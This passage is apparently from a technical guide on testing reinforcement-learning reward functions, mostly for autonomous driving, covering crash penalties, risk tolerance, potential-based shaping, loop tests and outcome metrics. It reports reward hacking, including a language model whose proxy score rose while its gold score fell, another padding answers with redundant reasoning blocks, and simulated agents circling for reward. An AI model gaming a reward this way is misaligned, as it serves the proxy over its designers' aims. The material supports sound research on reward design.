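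In some simulations, tolerance for risk is intentional. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each agent 0.25 per waypoint and draws the weight of its collision penalty at random between 0 and 1, so that the simulated roads have different kinds of driver. Even at the maximum weight, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is only 2, so an agent that reaches nine waypoints and then crashes gets a slightly higher return than one that stands still, ignoring the smaller terms. This may be what the designer wants for simulated traffic, but the same numbers would be a poor basis for deciding whether a real car should drive at all.

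Knox and colleagues reply that those who argue for small penalties confuse the task with the method of learning it. The largest penalty that still leaves driving worthwhile depends on how well the agent currently drives. At the junction, it is about 17 for an agent that crashes on one crossing in ten, and about 1,800 for one that crashes on one in a thousand. No single penalty suits all of training, but the definition of the task should not change as the agent improves.

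They propose setting the true reward to match the risk tolerance people want, then starting training with a smaller collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The reduced penalty is a temporary form of reward shaping (extra reward meant to help learning), and once it ends the agent optimises the true reward. Training could also start from a policy that already drives well enough that a large penalty wouldn't deter it from driving.

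This separates the two problems, but Knox and colleagues left it to later research to show that it works in practice. One difficulty is that a large penalty makes the agent's estimates of future return jump near a collision, and such jumps are hard to learn. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* addresses this by learning one estimate for collisions and another for efficiency and smoothness, then adding them. However, that system's penalties were in the tens of thousands, not the millions.

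The training software can also undo the penalty. Many setups clip rewards, which means they limit every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. Knox warns about this using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If staying parked returns 0, an agent trained on the reward as written is indifferent between driving and staying parked at about one crash in a million trips. After clipping, the collision reward is −1 and the agent is indifferent at one crash in two trips. A tester should calculate p from the rewards the learning algorithm receives as well as from those in the paper.

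Even without clipping, an agent at the target rate would crash only once in 5 million crossings. A training run of a million crossings would probably contain no crash, so its average return would be the same whether the penalty was 10 or 9 million. The right penalty defines the task correctly, but showing that a car meets the standard requires other evidence, such as tests that stage dangerous situations.

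### Whose risk tolerance, and how to measure it

The calculation gives a precise number for the reward, but the human number it is compared with is much less precise. Designers have no official figure to copy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that they commonly set collision penalties by hand, and that the main vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, don't define safety in a way that could be used in a reward function.

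Knox and colleagues infer rough bounds from American law, which lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving. On this reasoning, society accepts one crash per 112,000 km and rejects one per 3,000 km, so its indifference point lies somewhere between. The inference is loose because legislators did not set the driving age by weighing crashes per kilometre, and early driving also gives teenagers practice that makes their later driving safer. A ban on drunk driving is only a small inconvenience when a taxi is available, so it is weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept for a trip they could not make otherwise.

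Asking people directly also has problems. The continuity axiom describes a rational agent, and Knox and colleagues concede that people find it hard to score trajectories in a way that fits utility theory. Some drivers stay at home in severe weather, which suggests that they have a threshold, but hardly anyone has a stable opinion on whether one crash in five million crossings is acceptable when one in a million is not. People also differ in what they stand to gain, since a passenger benefits from the trip while a pedestrian on the route only bears the risk.

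A less direct way to measure accepted risk is to express every outcome of a drive in a currency, as Knox and colleagues suggest. They point out that governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. In the AAA Foundation's figures for drivers in their forties, about one crash in 280 is fatal. If each fatal crash kills one person, the average crash costs about $41,000 in lives alone. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 more to the passengers than staying at home, a reward built on these prices would accept one crash in about 41,000 km. If the kilometre is worth only 10 cents more, the figure is about 410,000 km. Including injuries and damage would raise both distances.

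These estimates differ by a factor of ten because of one assumption about the value of a trip. They are too imprecise to show whether a new reward should require 50,000 km or 500,000 km between crashes, but they are good enough to reject a reward that accepts a crash every kilometre.

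## Checking individual terms for hints, gaps and loops

The crash and risk tests find an error only if the tester thinks of the right trajectories. For example, the roundabout reward in the survey includes a penalty for steering, but the penalty doesn't affect the calculated returns because Knox and colleagues assumed a car that never turns its wheels. A tester who reads the reward one term at a time will notice the penalty and can ask what it is meant to measure.

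### Outcomes and hints

Some terms measure an outcome people care about, such as a collision or a late arrival. Others are hints, which reward a way of driving that usually leads to good outcomes, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Adding hints to a reward is a form of reward shaping. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning both advise against this, because a designer should reward what the agent should achieve and leave the method to the agent.

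One reward in the survey subtracts 0.01 for each lane change. This discourages needless lane changes, which are bad driving, but it also penalizes a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues argue that a term for fuel cost doesn't have the same fault, even though it discourages a car from accelerating out of danger, because fuel is a real cost. If the term is weighted correctly, the agent will use fuel whenever safety is worth more. A lane change does no harm in itself, so an agent that avoids one may give up something valuable without gaining anything.

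Telling hints from outcomes takes judgement. The roundabout reward comes from *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019), which added the steering penalty to make driving smoother. The penalty is half the square of the steering angle, so a steady curve around the roundabout is penalised more than a slight wobble on a straight road. The term therefore measures straightness rather than the smoothness that passengers value, which makes it a hint. A bonus for driving in the right-hand lane is harder to classify, because some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are overtaking.

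Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications and judged that 13 used shaping, 4 did not, and 2 were arguable. Eight of the 13 were among the papers they examined closely. None of the eight separated its hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints could change which policy is best, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Hints remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists rewards for heading alignment and steering smoothness among those in regular use.

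Hints are meant to speed up learning, but Jaeger and colleagues found that they can hinder it. PPO, the learning algorithm they used, failed to optimise a popular shaped driving reward when each update drew on a larger batch of data. With their simple route-completion reward, larger batches improved the driving. This evidence covers one algorithm and one family of rewards, so it doesn't show that hints are useless in general. Hints can also be added in a way that doesn't change the task.

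### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add a reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping, where Φ is the *potential*, a number the designer gives each state to express how promising it is. In a driving task, it might be minus the distance to the destination. With γ = 1, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back.

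Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For a trajectory of N steps, the return with hints is therefore

G′(τ) = G(τ) + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so subtracting Φ(s₀) affects all policies equally. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. The hints then shift every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, including which ones are optimal.

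*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that hints can make an agent prefer the wrong goal if the final potential is not zero. In its example, a run can end at one of two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With hints, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. The final potential must also be zero when a run stops at a time limit.

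The CARLA reward breaks this rule. All its terms are changes between steps, so without discounting, its progress term has the potential-based form, with Φ equal to the reward for the distance covered so far. But the drive that crashes halfway ends with a potential of 500. If progress were only a hint, the last step would have to subtract those 500 points. It would also have to subtract the 1,000 points from a successful drive, and the designer would then need a separate reward for arriving. CARLA has none, so its progress term is the main objective, and the drive that crashes halfway still earns half the progress reward.

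Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extended this result to cases where the designer already knows that some transitions are impossible, provided the agent might be able to control which of the remaining ones occurs. They also showed that potential-based hints add up to the same total on any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and length.

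A tester can quickly check whether a published term is potential-based by comparing two trajectories that start in the same state and reach the same end state at the same time. A potential-based term gives both the same total. Suppose two cars leave the same point and reach the same destination at the same moment, but one moves aside for a cyclist. A penalty for leaving the lane centre gives them different totals, so it can't be potential-based.

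The theorem guarantees that the ranking of policies stays the same, but not that the agent learns quickly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal value of every state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which should be the best possible potential. An agent whose initial value estimates were all 1, or all −1, had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0.01, it converged quickly.

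### The loop test

When γ = 1, potential-based hints add up to zero around any closed loop, because the loop ends in the state where it began. This suggests testing a complete reward function by choosing a cycle that makes no progress on the task and adding up every reward along it. If the total is positive, the agent can keep increasing its return by repeating the cycle until the episode ends.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, gives an example. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any other step gives −1. If a hint adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Moving back and forth then gains 1 per pair of steps, so enough repetitions are worth more than the goal. If the hint instead comes from a potential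 that rises by 3 per position, a step back gives −4, and the pair totals −2, the same as without hints.

Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Chen and colleagues' roundabout reward has a similar loop. Every tenth of a second, the car receives its speed in metres per second, capped at 5, minus 0.1. It loses 10 for a collision and 1 for being more than 2 metres from its route. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 125 metres, which takes 25 seconds at 5 metres per second. The time limit is 50 seconds. The returns below ignore the steering penalty.

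| Drive | Reward per step | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 25 seconds | 4.9 | 1,225 |
| Arrives after 50 seconds, at half the speed | 2.4 | 1,200 |
| Circles for 50 seconds | 4.9 | 2,450 |
| Circles for 50 seconds, always off the route | 3.9 | 1,950 |

Speed multiplied by time is distance, so this reward gives roughly 10 points per metre travelled in any direction. Arriving ends the episode, so the car stops collecting points. If leaving the route did not also end the episode, a car that kept circling would collect about twice as many points as one that arrived. Neither the off-route penalty, even if applied at every step, nor the steering penalty would prevent this. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, a car with 3 metres between its axles steers at about 0.15 radians, so the steering penalty would subtract between 5 and 6 points over the whole 50 seconds.

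In the actual task, the episode ends when the agent leaves the route, and Chen and colleagues do not report any agent circling. Their best agent reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs in dense traffic, and almost all its failures were collisions with the vehicle in front. The loop is dangerous for someone who reuses the reward with a different termination rule.

A more robust version would give 10 points for each metre by which the car shortens the remaining route. Arriving after 25 seconds would still earn 1,225 points, but a full lap would earn nothing for progress and lose 0.1 points per step. This removes the incentive to drive laps, but a crash halfway would still score higher than staying parked.

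A tester has to choose the loop carefully, because a positive total is correct when the loop is the task, as with laps in a racing game. The tester should also add up the whole reward, since a single term can look worse than it is. The motorway reward in the survey gives 0.5 for overtaking, which a car could collect repeatedly by dropping back and passing the same vehicle again. But it also gives 1 per step at 80 km/h and nothing at 40. If a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, a car that slows to 40 km/h for two seconds covers 22 metres, and driving the same distance at 80 km/h would have earned about 30 points, far more than the 0.5 for overtaking again.

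Discounting can produce a false alarm when checking for loops. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the destination, γ is 0.99 and a car is parked 100 metres away. The car receives a hint of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step for staying still. This is harmless because the discounted hints add up to 100 whether the car stays parked forever or reaches the destination. A tester should therefore leave out any terms known to be potential-based when adding up the rewards around a loop.

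### Tracing a bad habit to the reward

The loop test needs no trained agent. Once an agent has been trained, its mistakes can help the tester find other loopholes, meaning undesirable behaviour that the reward encourages. Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the observed trajectory and of a copy changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour, since any other difference between the two could also explain a gap in return. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the copy does, the fault may lie in the training.

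*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) describes cars that weaved from side to side near the lane centre. The reward at that stage had terms for speed and for distance from the centre, and the researchers noticed that weaving earned almost as much as driving straight.

With the weights from Toromanoff and colleagues' final reward, the difference in score between weaving and driving straight can be small. Suppose a car swings 20 centimetres to either side over every 20 metres. It is 13 centimetres off centre on average, which lowers its reward by 0.03 per step out of a maximum of 1. Driving straight still scores higher, so weaving is not strictly a loophole, but the agent has little reason to stop. Toromanoff and colleagues added a penalty for pointing away from the direction of the lane, which increases the reduction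 for the same car to about 0.15 per step. The comparison is therefore more informative if the tester reports the size of the gap as well as which version scores higher.

Knox and colleagues found the clearest loophole in the racing game. One version of its reward multiplies the car's speed by cos α − d, where α is the angle between the car and the track and d is the distance from the middle of the road. If two cars point along the track at the same speed, one half a unit off centre earns half as much per step as one in the centre. A fast racing line cuts corners, and the researchers who used the game reported that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

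Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes, such as endless circling, in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already removed these by trial and error. If so, an untested reward is more likely to contain a loop than a published one.

### Missing and double-counted terms

An outcome that a reward function omits has no effect on the agent's reward. Knox and colleagues compared the ten reward functions with a list of things that matter in driving, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. They judged that each one omitted at least one item. Such comparisons are subjective, partly because a term may cover only some of an item. For example, a penalty on acceleration accounts for some discomfort, but not for the fright of a passenger whose car brakes safely but late.

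The roundabout reward has no term for arriving. A car that stops one metre short of the goal and waits for the time limit earns a return of 1,190, only 35 less than one that arrives. Scoring progress as a share of the route leaves a related gap, because a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out.

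The opposite error is to count one outcome twice. Suppose a driving reward has a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. If a crash does $5,000 of damage to the car and both penalties include it, the reward subtracts $10,000. Deleting either penalty would leave out other outcomes, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then dropping the last part.

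Double counting does not always distort the ranking, since a designer may have set both weights with the overlap in mind. But it makes the combined weight harder to see, and changing one penalty later may have an unintended effect.

### Incomplete descriptions

None of these checks is reliable if the tester doesn't know the whole problem. Of the ten papers examined closely, only the one on CIRL described its problem in full.

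In their roundabout paper, Chen and colleagues describe all five terms of the reward but do not mention that leaving the lane ends the episode, which Knox and colleagues learned by correspondence. Without that detail, a reader could reasonably conclude that circling gives twice as much reward as arriving. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also tend to have worse reward functions, but they did not test this.

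### Which failures prove a flaw

In the journal version of their work, Knox and colleagues treat five failures as proof of a problem: unsafe shaping, a wrong ranking of trajectories, too much tolerance of risk, a learnable loophole and a missing outcome. They treat double-counted terms, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description only as warnings. Their 2021 preprint treated a missing outcome as only a warning. Treating it as proof is fair when everyone agrees that the outcome matters, as with reaching the destination, but harder to defend for something like wear on the car, which a designer might reasonably leave out of a short simulated task.

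Classifying a hint as unsafe shaping also doesn't prove that it does harm. Ng and colleagues' converse means that a hint without the potential-based form can change the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily in the one being tested. On an empty, straight road, a penalty for leaving the lane centre may do no harm. A hint that fails this check has no guarantee of preserving the best policy. To show actual harm, a tester has to find two trajectories that the hint puts in the wrong order, such as one in which the car swerves around a cyclist and one in which it stays in the middle of the lane and passes too close.

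## Comparing return with the outcomes the designer wants

Training an agent can expose errors in the reward function that no tester thought to look for, because the agent may find high-return trajectories nobody imagined. The designer can compare the agent's return with an outcome metric, such as the share of trips that end safely at the destination. If the return rises during training while the outcome metric stalls or gets worse, the reward probably favours behaviour the designer doesn't want.

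### Logging two curves

The designer should choose the outcome metric, the test conditions, and the number of test episodes before training starts. A designer who chooses later may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the finished agent look good. During training, the designer regularly pauses learning, runs the current policy on the test episodes, and records the average return and the outcome separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this at up to 20 evenly spaced points in each training run.

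One outcome metric is rarely enough. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement but prevents collisions, which raises the miles per collision. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest reading the two figures together. Even together, they don't measure passengers' comfort or the cost of fuel.

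*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models with rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, a proxy score based on the reward and a "gold" score taken as the standard both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy had reached 72% but the gold score had fallen to about 28%, a decline that a designer tracking only the proxy would have missed.

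A faulty reward may not produce the usual signs of trouble in training. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) subtracted 1 from every reward given to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The true return fell from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250, depending on how long the agent trained on the altered reward, but training did not break down numerically. The constant shift probably did harm because an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes lost more reward.

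A short pause in the outcome curve is weaker evidence of a faulty reward than a long decline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, reports that the measured curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. An outcome may also stall because it has reached its maximum. If the return and outcome curves are both flat, the agent may not be learning at all, and comparing them reveals little about the reward.

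### Reading a scatter plot

A scatter plot can compare many policies at once. Each point is a policy, with its average return on the horizontal axis and its outcome metric on the vertical axis. If a higher outcome is better, the points should rise from left to right. If one point is further right but lower than another, the reward ranks those two policies wrongly by that metric.

Take four invented policies under the CARLA reward, which returns 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked:

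| Policy | Average return | Trips completed | Trips that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Completes 60% of trips, declines the rest | 602 | 60% | 0% |
| Completes half, crashes on half | 752 | 50% | 50% |
| Completes 90%, crashes on 10% | 953 | 90% | 10% |

The correlation between return and completed trips is 0.96, so the plot looks almost like a straight line, but leaving out the car that never moves lowers the correlation to 0.78. The policy that crashes on half its trips also has a higher return than the one that never crashes and completes more trips. A tester should therefore compare individual pairs of policies as well as look at the overall trend, especially among the policies with the highest returns, since training favours those. A second plot with crashes on the vertical axis would make this ranking error much easier to see.

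Each point can also stand for a single episode, but such a plot is harder to interpret. The CARLA reward gives more for a longer route, and a longer route offers more chances to crash. Crashes could therefore appear to rise with return simply because the routes differ in length. Testing every policy on the same routes and comparing averages avoids this problem. (If the vertical axis shows the return of a second reward function, the correlation can be turned into a distance between the two rewards, which comes up later.)

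### A perfect return on a compromised network

Researchers usually judge cyber defence agents by their average return per episode. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares this return with a count of compromised machines. The experiments use Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker spreads through a network while the agent restores machines or places decoys. The ground-truth score, where lower is better, is the larger of the number of machines compromised in the middle of each step and the number compromised at its end.

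Two of their reward functions are very simple. One gives 1 for every step that ends with no compromised machine, so the highest possible return over 100 steps is 100. The other subtracts 1 for every step that ends with all machines compromised, so its highest possible return is 0. The figures below are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

| Who moves first in each step | Reward for a clean network: compromised machines | Return | Penalty for total loss: compromised machines | Return |
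|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.9 | 100.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Defender | 0.3 | 93.5 | 9.0 | −2.6 |
| Random order | 6.9 | 25.1 | 12.5 | −0.5 |

With the penalty for total loss, the agent earned a perfect return of 0.0 while the attacker held 9.3 machines. The networks had 17.4 machines on average, so more than half were compromised. This reward doesn't distinguish between losing no machines and losing all but one.

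Even with the perfect return of 100, the attacker gained access to a machine on most steps. When the attacker moves first, it can take over a machine that the defender restores before the step ends, and the reward does not count this. The agent isn't at fault here, because 0.9 is the best achievable score, but an operator who saw only the return would not know about these takeovers.

Bates and colleagues report a poor correlation between return and ground-truth score across all five of their rewards. Part of this is unavoidable because each reward has its own scale. Comparing rows under one reward is fairer, although the order of moves changes the task. Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. A reward that subtracts 1 per compromised machine has an average return of −492.9 over 100 steps, which implies an average of 4.9 compromised machines at the end of each step. The ground-truth score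 cannot be lower than that, but they report 4.1. The two figures may come from different episodes.

The ground-truth score counts all machines equally, which is a weakness when some matter more than others. In a more realistic simulated company network, agents trained to keep the network clean scored 1.29, against 1.41 for agents trained on the simulator's standard reward. However, the attacker disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. An organisation that depends on that server might prefer the standard reward, but Bates and colleagues consider the first policy better aligned with the aims of security, partly because the attacker gained high-level access to operational machines only 0.33 times per episode instead of 8.12.

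### When a good reward looks bad

The rollout test evaluates a reward by the policy trained on it, so it produces a false negative when the reward is right but the training fails.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how hard this is to detect by watching the agent. In a five-by-five grid, the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for each step before that. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally gives a reward of −10. If the pit instead gives a reward of either 5 or 20, the agent learns to enter it.

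The agent dives into the pit in both cases, but for different reasons. With γ = 0.95, going to the goal, eight steps away, gives a discounted return of 6.38 from the start. Diving into the pit, four steps away, gives 4.00 when the pit's reward is 5 and 16.86 when it is 20. With a reward of 5, the optimal policy still goes to the goal, so the agent dives into the pit because it has not explored enough. With a reward of 20, diving into the pit is optimal, so the reward function is wrong.

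Few real tasks are small enough to solve exactly, so a tester can instead calculate the return of a successful demonstration. If the demonstration's return is higher than the trained agent's, the reward ranks the demonstration correctly and the training fell short. The tester can also repeat the training with another algorithm, since a failure that appears with only one algorithm is weak evidence against the reward.

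### When a bad reward looks good

The rollout test produces a false positive when the reward contains an error that the trained policy never reveals. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the reward looks correct.

Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, and the learned reward gives them 10, 0 and 5. The regret is zero while A is available. If something blocks A after deployment, the agent goes to C instead of B and the regret is 5. To find the error before deployment, the tester would have to block A and train or run the agent again.

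Changing how reliably actions work can also expose an error. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, called Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that lowers the return by 1 to avoid the risk of a fall that lowers it by 4. A tester who only ran rollouts without slipping could wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equivalent.

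The result may also depend on which policy the tester examines. Some methods learn a reward from demonstrations and train a policy alongside it. In a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, a policy trained this way had a ground-truth return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. But when they trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, its ground-truth return was −27.3. The learned reward seems to have been reasonable for the moves the first policy made and wrong for others. A tester should therefore train a new policy, preferably in a changed environment as well, though this still checks the reward only where the agent goes.

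### Trial and error in practice

Designers often repeat the rollout test, adjusting the reward after each run until the agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design, and all eight groups of driving researchers who described their design process to them had used it.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had refined their latest one by trial and error. To judge their rewards, 18 watched the agent after training, 15 plotted a performance metric over time, and six plotted the return. Only two scored example trajectories, although scoring them takes far less computation than training.

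To study the effects of trial and error, Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid world described earlier. The agent has 200 steps and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The outcome metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

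They trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards, ranked the rewards by the outcome metric, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates (the size of the adjustments an agent makes as it learns). They also used four learning algorithms to test 107 rewards written by experts. Across the six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

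In the most extreme case, a reward scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The first agent therefore avoided hunger on about 46 steps per episode, and the second on about one step in every 47 episodes. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its large gap, so luck had probably exaggerated it. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

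These results show that a reward can be *overfitted*, meaning it works well in the setting where someone tuned it and badly elsewhere. The low correlations also have other causes. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some rewards moved in the ranking because the objective had changed. The outcome metric also covers all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning ranks low even if the final policy is good.

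Booth and colleagues gave the 30 experts in their design study an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The software plotted the outcome metric and the return in separate graphs so that participants could compare them. Even so, only 47% of the submitted rewards had the right optimal policy when food and water were in opposite corners, compared with 83% when they were in adjacent corners. The software chose a new layout at random for each agent, so an expert who got easy layouts could see both curves rise and miss the error in the reward.

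Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to judging rewards one step at a time instead of by their sum. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. An agent that stays beside the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to food nine steps away and becomes thirsty there, it loses about 9 on the way back, as much as it would earn in 30 steps at the water. The optimal policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

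The experts also overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained the experts' rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one algorithm. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. But this definition of overfitting is loose, because each person tried an average of four rewards, and a rejected reward only had to do better with one of the three algorithms. In addition, most participants were students, and everyone worked on the same small task.

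The tuning was unnecessary because all the available algorithms could learn from a reward equal to the outcome metric, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This reward was the best one tested for two of the four algorithms. Nevertheless, 97% of the experts added hints.

### Comparing successive candidates

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an automated run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded in 89% of test episodes and the worst in none. The eight returns are on different scales, so choosing the best reward requires a common measure, such as the success rate.

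Return is still useful for comparing versions of a policy trained on the same reward. The study tested 30 changes to the design process and found that only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of each policy with the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last version. Another was to compare the candidate rewards by task success.

Successive winners did not generally become more like the benchmark's own reward. The study measured the difference with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is explained later. From the first round to the last, this distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also did not predict how well the trained policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of mostly locomotion tasks.

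The later rewards weren't necessarily bad, since the benchmark's reward contains hints of its own, and a reward with different hints may train an equally good policy. But a better policy is little evidence that the new reward ranks other behaviour correctly.

On seven of ten tasks, it also made little difference whether the model wrote all 16 candidate rewards at once or spread them over several rounds of refinement.

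When no success rate is available, some methods use a model to rate images of the agent's behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 for high-scoring policies, almost twice the error for weaker ones. The ratings are therefore least dependable for choosing between good candidates.

### How tuning spoils the outcome metric

Once a designer has used an outcome metric to choose a reward, a high score on that metric is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good, partly because the score may be high by luck. Suppose a designer tries 40 rewards, each of which trains a policy with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each policy on ten episodes. The chance that at least one policy succeeds in eight or more episodes is about 90%. The designer would probably pick that policy's reward and report a success rate of at least 80%, even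 though the policy's true rate is 50%.

More test episodes would reduce this error, but the reward could still be overfitted to the test conditions. Knox and colleagues point out that a designer tunes the reward with one algorithm and a fixed amount of training, then often trains the final agent for longer. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair because the reward suits the one used for tuning.

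*R²PO* (2026) describes an error that appeared only after long training. A language model earned a reward for marking its reasoning and its answer, but the reward didn't check whether each marker appeared only once, as the final evaluation required. The model had learned the basic format by step 100, but between steps 2,500 and 3,000 it began to add redundant blocks of reasoning, which the evaluation counted as failures. A designer who compared rewards after a few hundred steps would have missed the error.

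Tuning a reward to improve a metric can also produce bad behavior that the metric doesn't measure. If a designer keeps adjusting a driving reward until collisions disappear, the car may brake violently or rarely set off. The designer would notice this only by checking measures that weren't used in the tuning, such as passenger comfort or completed trips.

The designer should therefore hold back some tests until the reward is final. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for two new methods, which ranked first and second among eight on 21 tasks. Seven of those tasks had been used during development, so the paper repeated the ranking without them, and the two methods still came first and second. For a single reward function, the held-back tests could include new layouts, another learning algorithm and a longer training run.

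Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate in two cases. First, a designer may tune hints that are meant only to help the agent learn, because these are part of the learning method, not the task. Booth and colleagues also recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once to make learning easier. The second case is when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what counts as a good outcome. If a car reaches its destination but frightens its passengers, the designer may reasonably add comfort to the outcome metric and change the reward to match. The new reward then needs fresh test episodes, since the old ones influenced its design.

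## Scoring agreement with a person's ranking of trajectories

Tuning a reward by its outcome metric requires training a new agent for each attempt. The crash test avoids this by comparing two stored trajectories, but it only gives a pass or a fail, which doesn't help a designer choose between two flawed rewards. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) counts how often a reward ranks the two trajectories as a person does, over many such pairs, and turns the count into a score between −1 and 1. Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues worked out its properties and tested it with practitioners.

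### Counting agreements

A person looks at pairs of trajectories and decides which of each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The tester calculates the return of every trajectory and checks the same pairs. A pair is *concordant* if the returns come out in the person's order and *discordant* if they come out reversed. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

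TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. Without ties, the score is twice the share of concordant pairs minus 1, so a reward function that orders half the pairs as the person does scores 0.

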